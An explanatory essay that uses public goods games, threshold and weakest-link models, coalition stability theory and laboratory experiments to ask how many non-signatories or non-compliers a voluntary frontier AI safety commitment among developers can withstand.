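# Can a few non-signatories unravel a voluntary frontier AI safety commitment? Tipping points in public goods games

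## The public goods game and what counts as a defector

Economists use public goods games to study how groups provide, or fail to provide, public goods, which benefit every party whether or not it helped provide them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples, because one country's enjoyment of them leaves no less for its neighbours and nobody can shut a country out. A party that helps provide the good is a contributor, and one that does not is a defector, or a free rider if it still benefits.

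The companies that build the most capable AI models face this kind of choice when they promise to take safety measures at their own expense. Not all of them sign. Whether a few non-signatories can end cooperation among the rest depends on features that the simplest public goods game lacks. The game is useful here mainly because it shows which features those are.

### The linear game

Each of n parties starts with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. Every unit contributed returns an amount a, the marginal return, to each party, including those that gave nothing. If k parties contribute, a contributor ends with ak and a defector, which kept its unit, ends with 1 + ak. The parties face a dilemma because a is below 1 and na is above 1, so each unit contributed returns less than one unit to its contributor but more than one unit to the group.

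Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the general form, in which party i has an endowment y and may contribute any amount gᵢ up to y:

payoff of party i = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na

Contributing one more unit lowers a party's own payoff by 1 − a and raises the group's total by na − 1. In the laboratory sessions, each group had four members with 20 tokens each, and a was 0.4. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

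Suppose ten AI developers can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopter 1, with a = 0.3. Payoffs are relative to the state in which nobody adopts it, so universal defection scores zero. If all ten adopt it, each receives 3 and nets 2 after the cost. If one drops out, it receives 0.3 from each of the other nine, or 2.7, and bears no cost. The other nine also receive 2.7 but net 1.7 after the cost.

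| Contributors | Net payoff of each contributor | Net payoff of each defector | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A developer that defects saves 1 and loses the 0.3 that its own measure would have returned to it, so it gains 0.7. Its defection also takes 0.3 from each of the nine other developers, for a net group loss of 2. These amounts are the same however many of the others contribute.

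With fewer than four contributors, those who contribute do worse than if nobody did. Three developers pay 1 each and get back 0.9.

### Why this game has no tipping point

A dominant strategy is a choice that leaves a party better off than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In the linear game, defecting is the dominant strategy, so the only Nash equilibrium is for every party to defect. With two parties, the game is the prisoner's dilemma.

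A tipping point is the number of defectors at which one more causes a large, self-reinforcing fall in cooperation. This requires one party's defection to change what another gains by defecting, which never happens in this game. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, graphs the payoffs from defecting and from contributing as two parallel lines. Both rise with the number of contributors, and the payoff from defecting is always higher by the same amount.

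The break-even at four contributors does not change a developer's incentive to leave. Each of four contributors nets 0.2 and would net 0.9 by leaving, while each of three loses 0.1 and would net 0.6 by leaving. The gain from leaving is 0.7 in both cases, and it is the same in a group of ten. A developer that attends only to its own payoff would therefore already have left, whatever the size of the group. On these assumptions, a few defectors cannot unravel an agreement because no one would be cooperating in the first place.

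Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, reaches the same result for large populations in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Contributors die out from any starting mix, even one in which nearly everyone contributes, so the collapse has no critical point. It happens faster when groups are larger.

Hauert also describes the case where the return on a contribution exceeds its cost, which here means a above 1. Contributing then becomes dominant and defectors vanish. If a = 1.2 for the ten developers, a lone defector nets 10.8 while the others net 9.8 each, but it would net 11 by joining. Raising a past 1 changes the best choice for all ten developers at once. Whether a is above or below 1, the best choice does not depend on how many others have defected.

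Selfish and rational players do not cooperate even when the game is repeated a known number of times. Nobody contributes in the last round, so nobody can secure later cooperation by contributing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

*Conditional cooperation* (Gächter 2006) reports from dozens of laboratory experiments that people begin by giving much more than the theory predicts, then cut back as the rounds go on. In the sessions that Fehr and Gächter ran without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects gave nothing in the tenth and final round. The decline is as much of a problem for the theory as the generous start, because selfish players who understood the game would give nothing from the first round. Part of the decline may come from people learning how the game works, and part from people responding to one another, which is the part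 that could produce a tipping point.

### What has to be added

A tipping point must come from something outside the linear formula, and there are five main candidates. First, the good may need a minimum number of contributors, in which case one exit can destroy it. Second, the agreement may have a clause that releases every signatory once too few remain. Third, contributors may react to a free rider by stopping, even though the payoffs give them no new reason to. Fourth, rivalry can make contributors lose more by contributing as others defect, because a defector may take customers or a technical lead from them. Fifth, sanctions may deter defection only while there are few enough defectors to punish.

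Some changes to the formula work against collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Brennan and Brooks that public goods usually have diminishing returns, with each contribution adding less than the one before. Each exit then makes the remaining contributions worth more, so the other developers have less reason to leave. If the first two safety measures in the ten-developer example returned 1.2 to everyone and each later one only 0.3, defection would stop with two developers still contributing, though the good would be badly underfunded.

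*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay on AI systems that improve AI systems, describes the reverse case. Two players each decide whether to start the process, which carries a risk r. When the risks from two starters add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, while at r = 1/4 starting is worthwhile for both players. At r = 3/2, starting harms even the player that starts.

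If the second starter adds no risk beyond what the first has created, the game at r = 3/2 is instead a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both start. For example, each player who starts might gain 1, while both players each lose r once, whether one or both start. Starting then lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −1/2 if the other holds back, but raises it from −3/2 to −1/2 if the other has started, so a single defector is enough to give the other player a reason to start.

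### Why rivals might share an interest in safety

A voluntary frontier AI safety commitment is a public promise by developers of the most capable general-purpose models to take certain precautions. No law requires them to make it. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, for example, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Safety can be a public good even among competitors because each company pays for its own precautions, while a disaster at one may ruin the others.

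*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contains a commercial version of this argument, which doesn't depend on altruism. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry by eroding public trust and making the government feel it has to act, much as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. But the argument applies to only part of what companies call safety. A developer whose customers pay for reliable models recovers the cost of making them reliable, so it doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to do so.

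Competition also adds a drawback to cooperating that the linear game lacks. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with a *Newsweek* report on ice hockey players who went without helmets, many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. A developer that spends months on testing may have the same worry about a rival that doesn't.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines the shared disaster and the rivalry in one model. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities. Each earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do. Once the leader's capabilities outrun safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing, in which both firms develop at full speed. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is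 pacing, in which they hold development to a speed safety work can match. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The two ends of that range resemble the linear game with *a* below 1 and with *a* above 1, but the middle has no counterpart in that game. In the middle, one firm's expectations about the other could decide the outcome, so it is a more promising place to look for a tipping point. However, a model with two firms cannot show how many defectors a larger group would tolerate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already listed high shared losses from mutual defection among five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely.

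### Non-signatories and non-compliers

Payoffs in the formula depend on what companies contribute, regardless of whether they signed the commitment. People who talk about "defectors" from an AI safety commitment tend to conflate companies that didn't sign with companies that don't contribute, though the formula would often assign the two groups different payoffs.

A non-signatory is a developer that never joined a given commitment. It may still behave safely out of caution, to please its customers, or because it has made another promise. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, for example, joined the Seoul commitments but are not among the companies listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A non-signatory that takes the same precautions as the signatories counts as a contributor.

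A non-complier, meaning a developer that signed the commitment but does not keep it, is always a defector. In the linear game, it does as much damage as an outsider that takes no precautions, which is 0.3 to each of the other developers in the ten-developer example. Once parties react to one another, the two may have different effects, because the others can see who has not signed before they decide whether to take precautions, but may learn of a broken promise only after they have taken them.

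They may not learn of it at all. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it asks them to share more with trusted bodies such as their own governments. In the Paris declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Such wording leaves room for honest disagreement about whether a company has complied. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks teeth.

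The number of non-signatories is therefore a poor guide to the number of defectors. Suppose that seven of the ten developers sign, but two of them quietly skip the safety measure, and one of the three non-signatories adopts it. The six developers that contribute then net 0.8 each, and the four that defect net 1.8 each. Counting non-signatories would give three defectors, wrongly including the one that adopted the measure and leaving out the two signatories that skipped it.

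## How many contributors the good requires

In the linear game, every contribution adds the same amount to the public good, so every defector subtracts the same amount. Contributions to other goods combine differently, and how they combine determines how much damage each defector does. For example, de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes problems whose solution depends mainly on one actor's effort from those that need something from many.

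In the ten-developer example, the safety measure costs each adopter 1, and the complete good is worth 3 to every developer. The table shows what each developer receives, before subtracting any cost of its own, under four rules for combining contributions.

| Defectors | Additive | Threshold of eight | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
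| 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive column is the linear game. Each of the other columns has a single drop, and they differ only in where it comes.

### Threshold goods

A group obtains a threshold public good only if at least m of its n members contribute. Here n is 10 and m is 8. The first two developers to defect each save 1 and harm nobody, which raises the group's total payoff from 20 to 22, because the ninth and tenth contributions weren't needed. The third defection takes 3 from every developer and brings the total down to −7, since seven developers have contributed to a good that nobody gets.

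When exactly eight developers contribute, each of them is pivotal, because the group loses the good if any one leaves. A contributor that leaves saves 1 and loses 3, so it stays. The two defectors have no reason to join, because they already enjoy the good. This is a Nash equilibrium, and there are 45 like it, one for each possible pair of defectors. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would give up 1 and get nothing.

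The state with seven contributors is unstable. Any of the three defectors would gain 2 by contributing, and any of the seven contributors would gain 1 by quitting. If developers reconsider one at a time in random order, the next one has a 70 percent chance of being a contributor, which would then quit. With six contributors left, no single developer can restore the good by joining, so the rest quit as their turns come. The third defection is therefore a tipping point in the full sense, because it gives the remaining contributors a reason to quit.

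Sometimes the threshold is physical, as when a vaccine stops an epidemic only if enough people take it. Parties can also create a threshold by agreeing to a minimum participation rule, under which their promises bind only once a stated number have joined.

### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

The other two rules come from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the weakest-link rule, everyone receives the smallest amount any individual provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everyone receives the largest. If each party can only contribute or not, a weakest-link good is a threshold good with m = n, and a best-shot good is one with m = 1.

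A weakest-link good is the most fragile of the four, yet Hirshleifer showed that groups can be expected to underprovide it less severely than an additive good. A party that cuts its effort also cuts what it receives, so it cannot free-ride on the others. In the ten-developer example, it would save 1 and lose 3. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

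Best-shot goods have the opposite problem. Nine developers can defect without doing any damage if another provides the good, but each would prefer that someone else provide it, so underprovision tends to be worse than for an additive good. The problem shrinks if one party has enough at stake to provide the good regardless. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may be in this position for some goods. They use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the resources and incentives to provide a good whatever others do.

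*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory and strongly confirmed them. Free riding was lowest for the weakest-link good and highest for the best-shot good. However, the players moved in sequence, which reduces the need to guess what others will do. Guessing matters a great deal in a weakest-link game, because a party that expects even one other to fail has no reason to contribute.

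### When contributors are unreliable

Developers may fail to contribute without ever deciding to defect. A testing team may run out of time, or a new chief executive may drop a policy. Suppose each of the ten contributes with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the group obtains the good is then:

| Contributors needed | Each contributes with probability 0.9 | Each contributes with probability 0.8 |
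|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 68% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 11% |
| 1 of 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When each developer has a 0.9 chance of complying, allowing for two failures makes a commitment that would probably fail likely to succeed. If that chance drops to 0.8, the commitment is much more likely to fail even with this allowance, although on average only one more developer in ten doesn't comply.

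Independence is a strong assumption for companies that watch one another and face the same investors. If all ten always made the same choice, and each contributed with probability 0.9, the group would obtain the good 90 percent of the time, however many contributors it required. If they chose independently, the group would obtain it 35 percent of the time when all ten must contribute and 93 percent of the time when eight are enough.

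Unreliability also weakens each developer's incentive to contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer's contribution matters only if the other nine all contribute. At a reliability of 0.9, this happens 39 percent of the time, so contributing 1 returns an expected 1.16. At 0.88, it returns only 0.95. A developer maximizing its own payoff therefore stops contributing once it believes the others' reliability is below about 0.885. Since every developer can make the same calculation, a small loss of confidence could end cooperation before anyone has defected.

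With a threshold of eight, a contribution changes the outcome only if exactly seven of the other nine contribute. The probability of that is 17 percent at a reliability of 0.9, 30 percent at 0.8 and 7 percent at 0.5. A good worth 3 does not justify contributing at any of these reliabilities. A good worth 5 justifies it at 0.8, but not at 0.9, where the others will probably reach the threshold without help, or at 0.5, where they will probably fall short even with it.

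### One bad apple

*When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) examines whether a successful team lasts when the threshold game goes on indefinitely. Players revise their choices in response to what the others are doing. They usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher payoff, so over a long enough time the group moves back and forth between having a working team and having no contributors.

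An earlier paper, Myatt and Wallace (2003), in *Evolution in Teams*, gives a simple version of the condition for success. One player at a time, picked at random, reconsiders. Its cost and its valuation of the good differ slightly on each occasion, around averages c and v. Let ξ measure how much the cost varies, and κ how much the net benefit (valuation minus cost) varies. As this variation shrinks towards zero, the group spends almost all its time with a working team if

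(v − c)/κ > √(m − 1) × c/ξ

and almost all its time with no contributors if the inequality is reversed.

The formula compares how hard it is to break a team with how hard it is to build one. Whatever the threshold m, a single unlikely event can break a team of exactly m: one contributor's cost temporarily exceeds its valuation, and it quits. Building a team from nothing takes m − 1 unlikely events, because all but the last of the m volunteers must join before joining produces anything. Larger thresholds therefore make success harder to sustain.

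Suppose eight of the ten developers must contribute (m = 8), contributing costs each of them 1 (c = 1), and costs and net benefits vary equally. The group would then have the good most of the time only if it is worth more than about 3.6 to each developer. At a value of 5, the group would have the good nearly all the time. At 3, it would nearly always go without, even though each of eight contributors nets 2 while the team lasts.

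The 2008 paper adds that success depends on how costs correlate with valuations. If the players with the highest costs also value the good most, net benefits vary little between players, and contributors seldom want to quit. Among AI developers, the company that must spend most on precautions might also lose most from a disaster, which would help. A new entrant with expensive precautions and little to lose would be a less dependable member.

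The bad apple is an extra player added to a group that already has a working team. In a simulation in the 2003 paper, the good needed five contributors and was worth 4, and each of six players had an average cost of 1. When a seventh player with an average cost of 2 was added, the group usually went without the good, as long as random variation was small. But the seventh player was rarely part of a successful team, and it can only break a team that it has joined. Its high average cost therefore seems a weak explanation for such a large effect.

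*The evolution of collective action* (2005) describes a more convincing kind of bad apple, a player whose costs vary unusually widely. This player joins when its cost is low. The team then has one more contributor than it needs, so a reliable member may leave. The newcomer quits when its cost rises again, which leaves the team one short.

On this account, a developer that openly refuses to contribute could do less harm to a threshold good than a signatory that contributes only some of the time, because no other developer stops contributing in the expectation that it will. Myatt and Wallace take their result as a reason to limit the pool of possible contributors, and a working-paper version, *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2006), applies the idea to teams that write open-source software.

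When random variation is larger, a bigger pool also makes it easier to replace someone who leaves. In one of the 2003 calculations, with a threshold of ten, a group of 20 usually failed and a group of 50 usually succeeded. If a company leaves a commitment among ten, there are few others to replace it.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The calculations above assume that everyone knows m. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players know only a range for it. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments.

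Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. In one treatment the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from a range centred on 150 after the players had contributed. Before contributing, players announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves.

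The model behind the experiment predicts that behaviour will change sharply as the range of possible thresholds widens. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, each extra chip inside the range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. That makes the chip worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to the player who contributes it. The expensive chips cost €1, so contributing them can be an equilibrium only if R is at most 15.8. An extra chip is worth €1.55 when the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 when it is 20.

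| Threshold | Mean group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that were not certain to succeed had a 30 to 80 percent chance of success. In the 140–160 treatment, no group had any chance; the most any group contributed was 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. In the 100–200 treatment, one group had a 7 percent chance and the other nine had none.

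As uncertainty grew, average pledges rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while average contributions fell from 15.1 to 7.7, so counting pledges would not have predicted the collapse.

Later evidence is mixed. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, groups always provided the good when they knew the threshold, and did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds. But an experiment closely modelled on Barrett and Dannenberg's found no significant effect of uncertainty when contributions were added together. Six of ten groups reached a known threshold, and groups facing the 100–200 range had an average 50 percent chance of reaching theirs. In this experiment, expensive chips cost half as much as in Barrett and Dannenberg's, there were no practice rounds, and players mostly kept their pledges.

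The same experiment included a weakest-link version, in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. Nine of ten groups succeeded when each player knew that 15 chips were enough. When the requirement could be anything from 10 to 20, the average chance of success fell to 15 percent, although average contributions barely changed. A minority of low contributors made groups fail even when most players gave plenty.

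### Which safety measures fit which case

Matching these cases to AI safety measures relies on reasoning about how each measure works, not on data. Most measures also mix several cases.

**Shared research** is close to a best-shot good when the task is to find one method that works, because every developer can use a single published solution, though publishing it does not ensure that they will. It is closer to additive when the task is to collect evidence, such as reports of how models fail. In both cases, a few developers that publish nothing slow the work without stopping it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety knowledge eventually influences practice across the field, even if intellectual property rules restrict it for a while. They add that safety techniques are often closely tied to techniques that make models more capable, which gives developers a reason to keep them private.

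**Secure model weights** come closest to the weakest-link case. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If several companies have models with the same dangerous ability, a thief needs to steal only one, so everyone's protection depends on the least secure of these companies. Developers whose models lack the ability don't affect this, however poor their security. After the first theft, the other companies' security does less to keep the ability out of the wrong hands, though they still have a commercial reason to protect their models.

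The benefits of **common release tests**, which developers run before making a model public, are partly additive and partly dependent on a threshold. Each test may catch a fault in a developer's model, whatever other companies do. Customers and governments may also come to expect the test of every developer, but this probably takes a minimum number of adopters. Among ten developers, that expectation might survive two or three holdouts but not a fourth. Nobody knows the minimum, and it probably varies with the size and reputation of the companies. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that such an uncertain threshold would give each developer only a weak reason to adopt the test.

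**Avoiding a catastrophe that any one developer could cause** looks like another weakest-link good, because one careless company is enough. The resemblance is misleading when each company's chance of causing the catastrophe is small. Suppose that each defector has a probability p of causing it over some period, independently of the others, and that contributors have none. With d defectors, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

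1 − (1 − p)^d

With p = 5 percent:

| Defectors | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the last defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.2 points |

Every defector adds harm, starting with the first, and each adds slightly less than the one before, so there is no sudden jump. This is almost the additive case, and it turns into the weakest-link case, in which the first defector causes all the harm, only as p approaches 100 percent. When p is 5 percent, a developer that takes precautions while the other nine do not still reduces the risk by 3.2 percentage points, so "someone else will cause it anyway" is a poor reason to give up.

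These assumptions may not hold. Contributors are not perfectly safe, and developers that copy one another's methods may share the same faults, so their accidents would not be independent. Defectors are unlikely to be equally dangerous, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk depends only on how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety work.

The small decline in the steps can still change what some developers do. Suppose precautions cost a developer 1 and a catastrophe would cost it 22. Its precautions are worth 1.10 to it if nobody else defects, 1.05 if one other developer does, and 0.99 if two do, so it stops after the second defection. If a catastrophe would cost it 40, its precautions are worth 2 at first and still 1.26 when all nine others have defected. With this kind of good, defections can therefore spread only among developers that were already close to giving up their precautions.

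## How many signatories a voluntary agreement can hold

In the linear game, a developer deciding alone always gains by defecting, but several deciding together may gain by contributing, because each gets a return on the others' contributions as well as its own. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group that can gain this way, and calls a coalition of at least that size viable. In the ten-developer example, k is four. Members of a viable coalition do better than if nobody contributed, though outsiders do better still.

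Whether outsiders can make a coalition unviable depends on the good. In Schelling's lighthouse example, shipowners need only enough members to spread the cost thinly, however many other ships use the light. In his whaling example, whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit, so their coalition depends on how many stay outside. The linear game resembles the lighthouse, since a coalition of four developers gains on net whether there are six outsiders or sixty.

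### When nobody gains by leaving or joining

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that its parties stay because it is in their own interest. Economists often use a test they first developed for cartels, which counts a coalition as stable if no signatory gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

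In the linear game, each of k signatories nets ka − 1. What a signatory gets by leaving depends on how the other k − 1 respond:

- If (k − 1)a is above 1, the others still profit from the agreement and carry on. The leaver receives (k − 1)a at no cost, which is 1 − a more than it had as a signatory, so it leaves.
- If (k − 1)a is 1 or less, the others no longer profit and stop contributing. The leaver gets nothing, so it stays as long as ka − 1 is above zero.

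The agreement is therefore internally stable only at the smallest k for which ka is above 1, which is the same number as Schelling's k. It is externally stable too, because an outsider that joined would lose 1 − a. With a = 0.3, the stable size is four:

| Signatories | Net payoff of one that stays | Payoff of one that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

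An agreement can therefore be stable with six non-signatories, but it collapses if any of its four signatories leaves. Larger agreements could survive a departure, so members leave until only four remain.

The stable agreement is worth much less than full participation, with a group total of 8 instead of 20. Other values of a show that a stable agreement is either narrow or not worth much:

| Marginal return a | Stable number of signatories | Group total at that number | Group total if all ten sign |
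|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

If contributions bring a low return, the agreement is profitable only with every signatory, so nobody can leave without making it unprofitable. Two signatories are enough when the return is high, so everyone else can benefit from their contributions without making any.

Barrett used two different models and reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion, that treaties can do little to improve on what countries would achieve without cooperating when many of them share the resource. The first model determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the conduct of outsiders together. The second is a game that countries repeat forever, in which a threat to punish a defector counts only if the countries would not later agree to call the punishment off. The linear game gives the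 same result, because the stable size depends on a and not on n. With a = 0.3 and a hundred developers, the stable size would still be four, and the agreement would produce only 4 percent of the possible gain.

Separate agreements could hold more developers than a single one. Schelling points out that once a first coalition has committed, the outsiders may be able to form another. If four of the remaining six developers signed a second agreement, each would net 1.4 instead of the 1.2 it gets as an outsider. If one of them then left, the other three would net 1.1 by continuing to contribute and 1.2 by stopping, so they would stop, and the leaver would gain nothing. The same holds for the first four. As long as each group assumes the other will keep contributing, the two agreements together keep eight developers contributing, and all ten developers net a total of 16.

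### Whether the remaining signatories would stop

The result depends on signatories stopping when the agreement becomes unprofitable. If one of the four left and the other three carried on at a loss of 0.1 each, the leaver would get 0.9, instead of the nothing it would get if they stopped. That is more than the 0.2 it had as a signatory, so it would leave, and an agreement of four would not be stable.

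Signatories might also quit earlier than the theory assumes. If nine developers could convince the tenth that they would all quit if it left, the tenth would stay, because it would get 2.0 by staying and nothing by leaving. But once it had left, each of the nine would lose 1.7 by quitting. The tenth therefore has good reason to doubt the threat, since a threat to quit is believable only when those who make it have little to lose.

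The reaction of the others matters less if the good has a tipping point. Wagener and de Zeeuw (2021), in *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points*, studied users of a lake that pollution can push into a much worse state. They found that the danger of tipping makes the stable coalition larger, because it gives each member less reason to free ride. In the ten-developer example, leaving is worth 0.7 to a developer if the others carry on. If every developer would also suffer an extra loss of more than 0.7 when fewer than seven contributed, none of seven signatories would gain by leaving, even if the other six stayed. Wagener and de Zeeuw add that restoring the lake usually takes more cooperation than protecting it, and that a coalition large enough to restore it may not be stable.

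The theory also assumes that signatories keep their promises for as long as the agreement lasts. In the linear game, each signatory could stay in the agreement and save 0.7 by quietly skipping the safety measure. The stable size calculation therefore applies to decisions to sign or leave, and something else has to secure compliance.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, built compliance into a laboratory experiment in order to study membership on its own. They put students at the University of Amsterdam into groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round each player received 20 points, and the group went through three steps:

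1. Each player said whether it was willing to join an organisation whose members would have to contribute all their points.
2. The volunteers learned how many there were and voted on whether to go ahead. The organisation formed only if all of them accepted, and its members shared a cost of 2 points.
3. Members' points went to the public good automatically. Outsiders, or all four players if there was no organisation, chose their contributions freely.

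The marginal return was 0.4 in some groups and 0.65 in others. The smallest profitable organisation therefore had three members in the first case and two in the second. The theory predicts that organisations of exactly this size will form and that the remaining players will free ride. The volunteers' votes went differently:

| Volunteers | Organisations accepted, a = 0.4 | Organisations accepted, a = 0.65 |
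|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

At the lower return, players almost never accepted an organisation that would lose them money, as the theory assumes. But they also rejected most of the profitable organisations that left someone out. Of the organisations that formed, 83 percent included all four players at the lower return and 68 percent at the higher one. Most volunteers expected everyone to volunteer, so players had not ended up in large organisations by mistake.

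Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by a dislike of unfair outcomes. At a return of 0.4, each member of a three-player organisation earns 23.3 points, while an outsider who contributes nothing earns 44. If nobody contributes, everyone has 20. A volunteer who refuses therefore gives up 3.3 points and reduces the free rider's payoff by 24. Refusing is worthwhile if the volunteer minds each point of the free rider's lead as much as losing 0.16 of a point. At a return of 0.65, the volunteer would have to mind it as much as losing 0.89 of a point. Players accepted three-player organisations more often at that return, which fits this explanation.

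Fairness is probably not the whole explanation, because players lost less by refusing than the theory implies. At the lower return, players without an organisation still contributed 4.2 points on average and ended with about 22.5 points each. A three-player organisation would have given its members less than a point more, unless the outsider also contributed. At the higher return, players without an organisation averaged about 33.6 points, while members of a two-player organisation would have had 25, plus any gain from the outsiders' contributions. The same four players also played the next round together, so a refusal might persuade the one who had stayed out to volunteer.

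The option to form organisations raised contributions overall. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points out of 20, compared with 5.0 in groups without the option. At the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that may be due to chance.

Kosfeld and colleagues see a parallel in reactions to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States declined to ratify. In 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. In 2006, an advisory council told the Dutch government not to hold too tightly to the Kyoto criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. Both reactions are consistent with resentment of a free rider, but also with a judgment that the treaty could achieve little without such a large emitter.

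Other experiments support the pessimistic theory more closely. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required members to act fully in their joint interest. Asking less of members did not attract more players. Contributions improved when each member could propose a minimum and the lowest proposal applied to all. However, in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), they report a trade-off between how many players join and how much they commit to, which left voluntary coalitions less effective than compulsory ones.

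### Minimum participation rules

Minimum participation rules are nearly universal in environmental treaties. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. A convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by all its parties. Because the first two rules set thresholds for shares as well as for the number of parties, a few large countries could have blocked either treaty, while many small ones could have stayed out without blocking it.

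If the agreement takes effect only when all ten developers sign, each of them is pivotal. When the other nine sign, the tenth nets 2.0 by signing and nothing by refusing. Developers don't have to believe that the others would abandon a profitable agreement out of spite, because the rule cancels it automatically if anyone refuses. The drawback is that any single developer can block the agreement, whatever its reason.

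If the rule requires nine of the ten developers to sign, the agreement can survive one refusal. The developer that stays out does better than the signatories, so every developer would like to be that one, but the agreement fails if two stay out. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, show that in the linear game, whenever a rule requires m members and m members are enough to make the agreement profitable, in equilibrium either exactly m join or the agreement does not form.

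Developers that hope to free ride might still vote for a strict rule. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model countries that choose the rule before deciding whether to join, and find that they choose to constrain themselves. If no developer knows in advance who will end up outside, each expects a tenth of the group's total payoff, or 2.0 under a rule of ten, 1.8 under a rule of nine and 0.8 under a rule of four, so each prefers the rule of ten. A developer confident of being the one left out would prefer the rule of nine.

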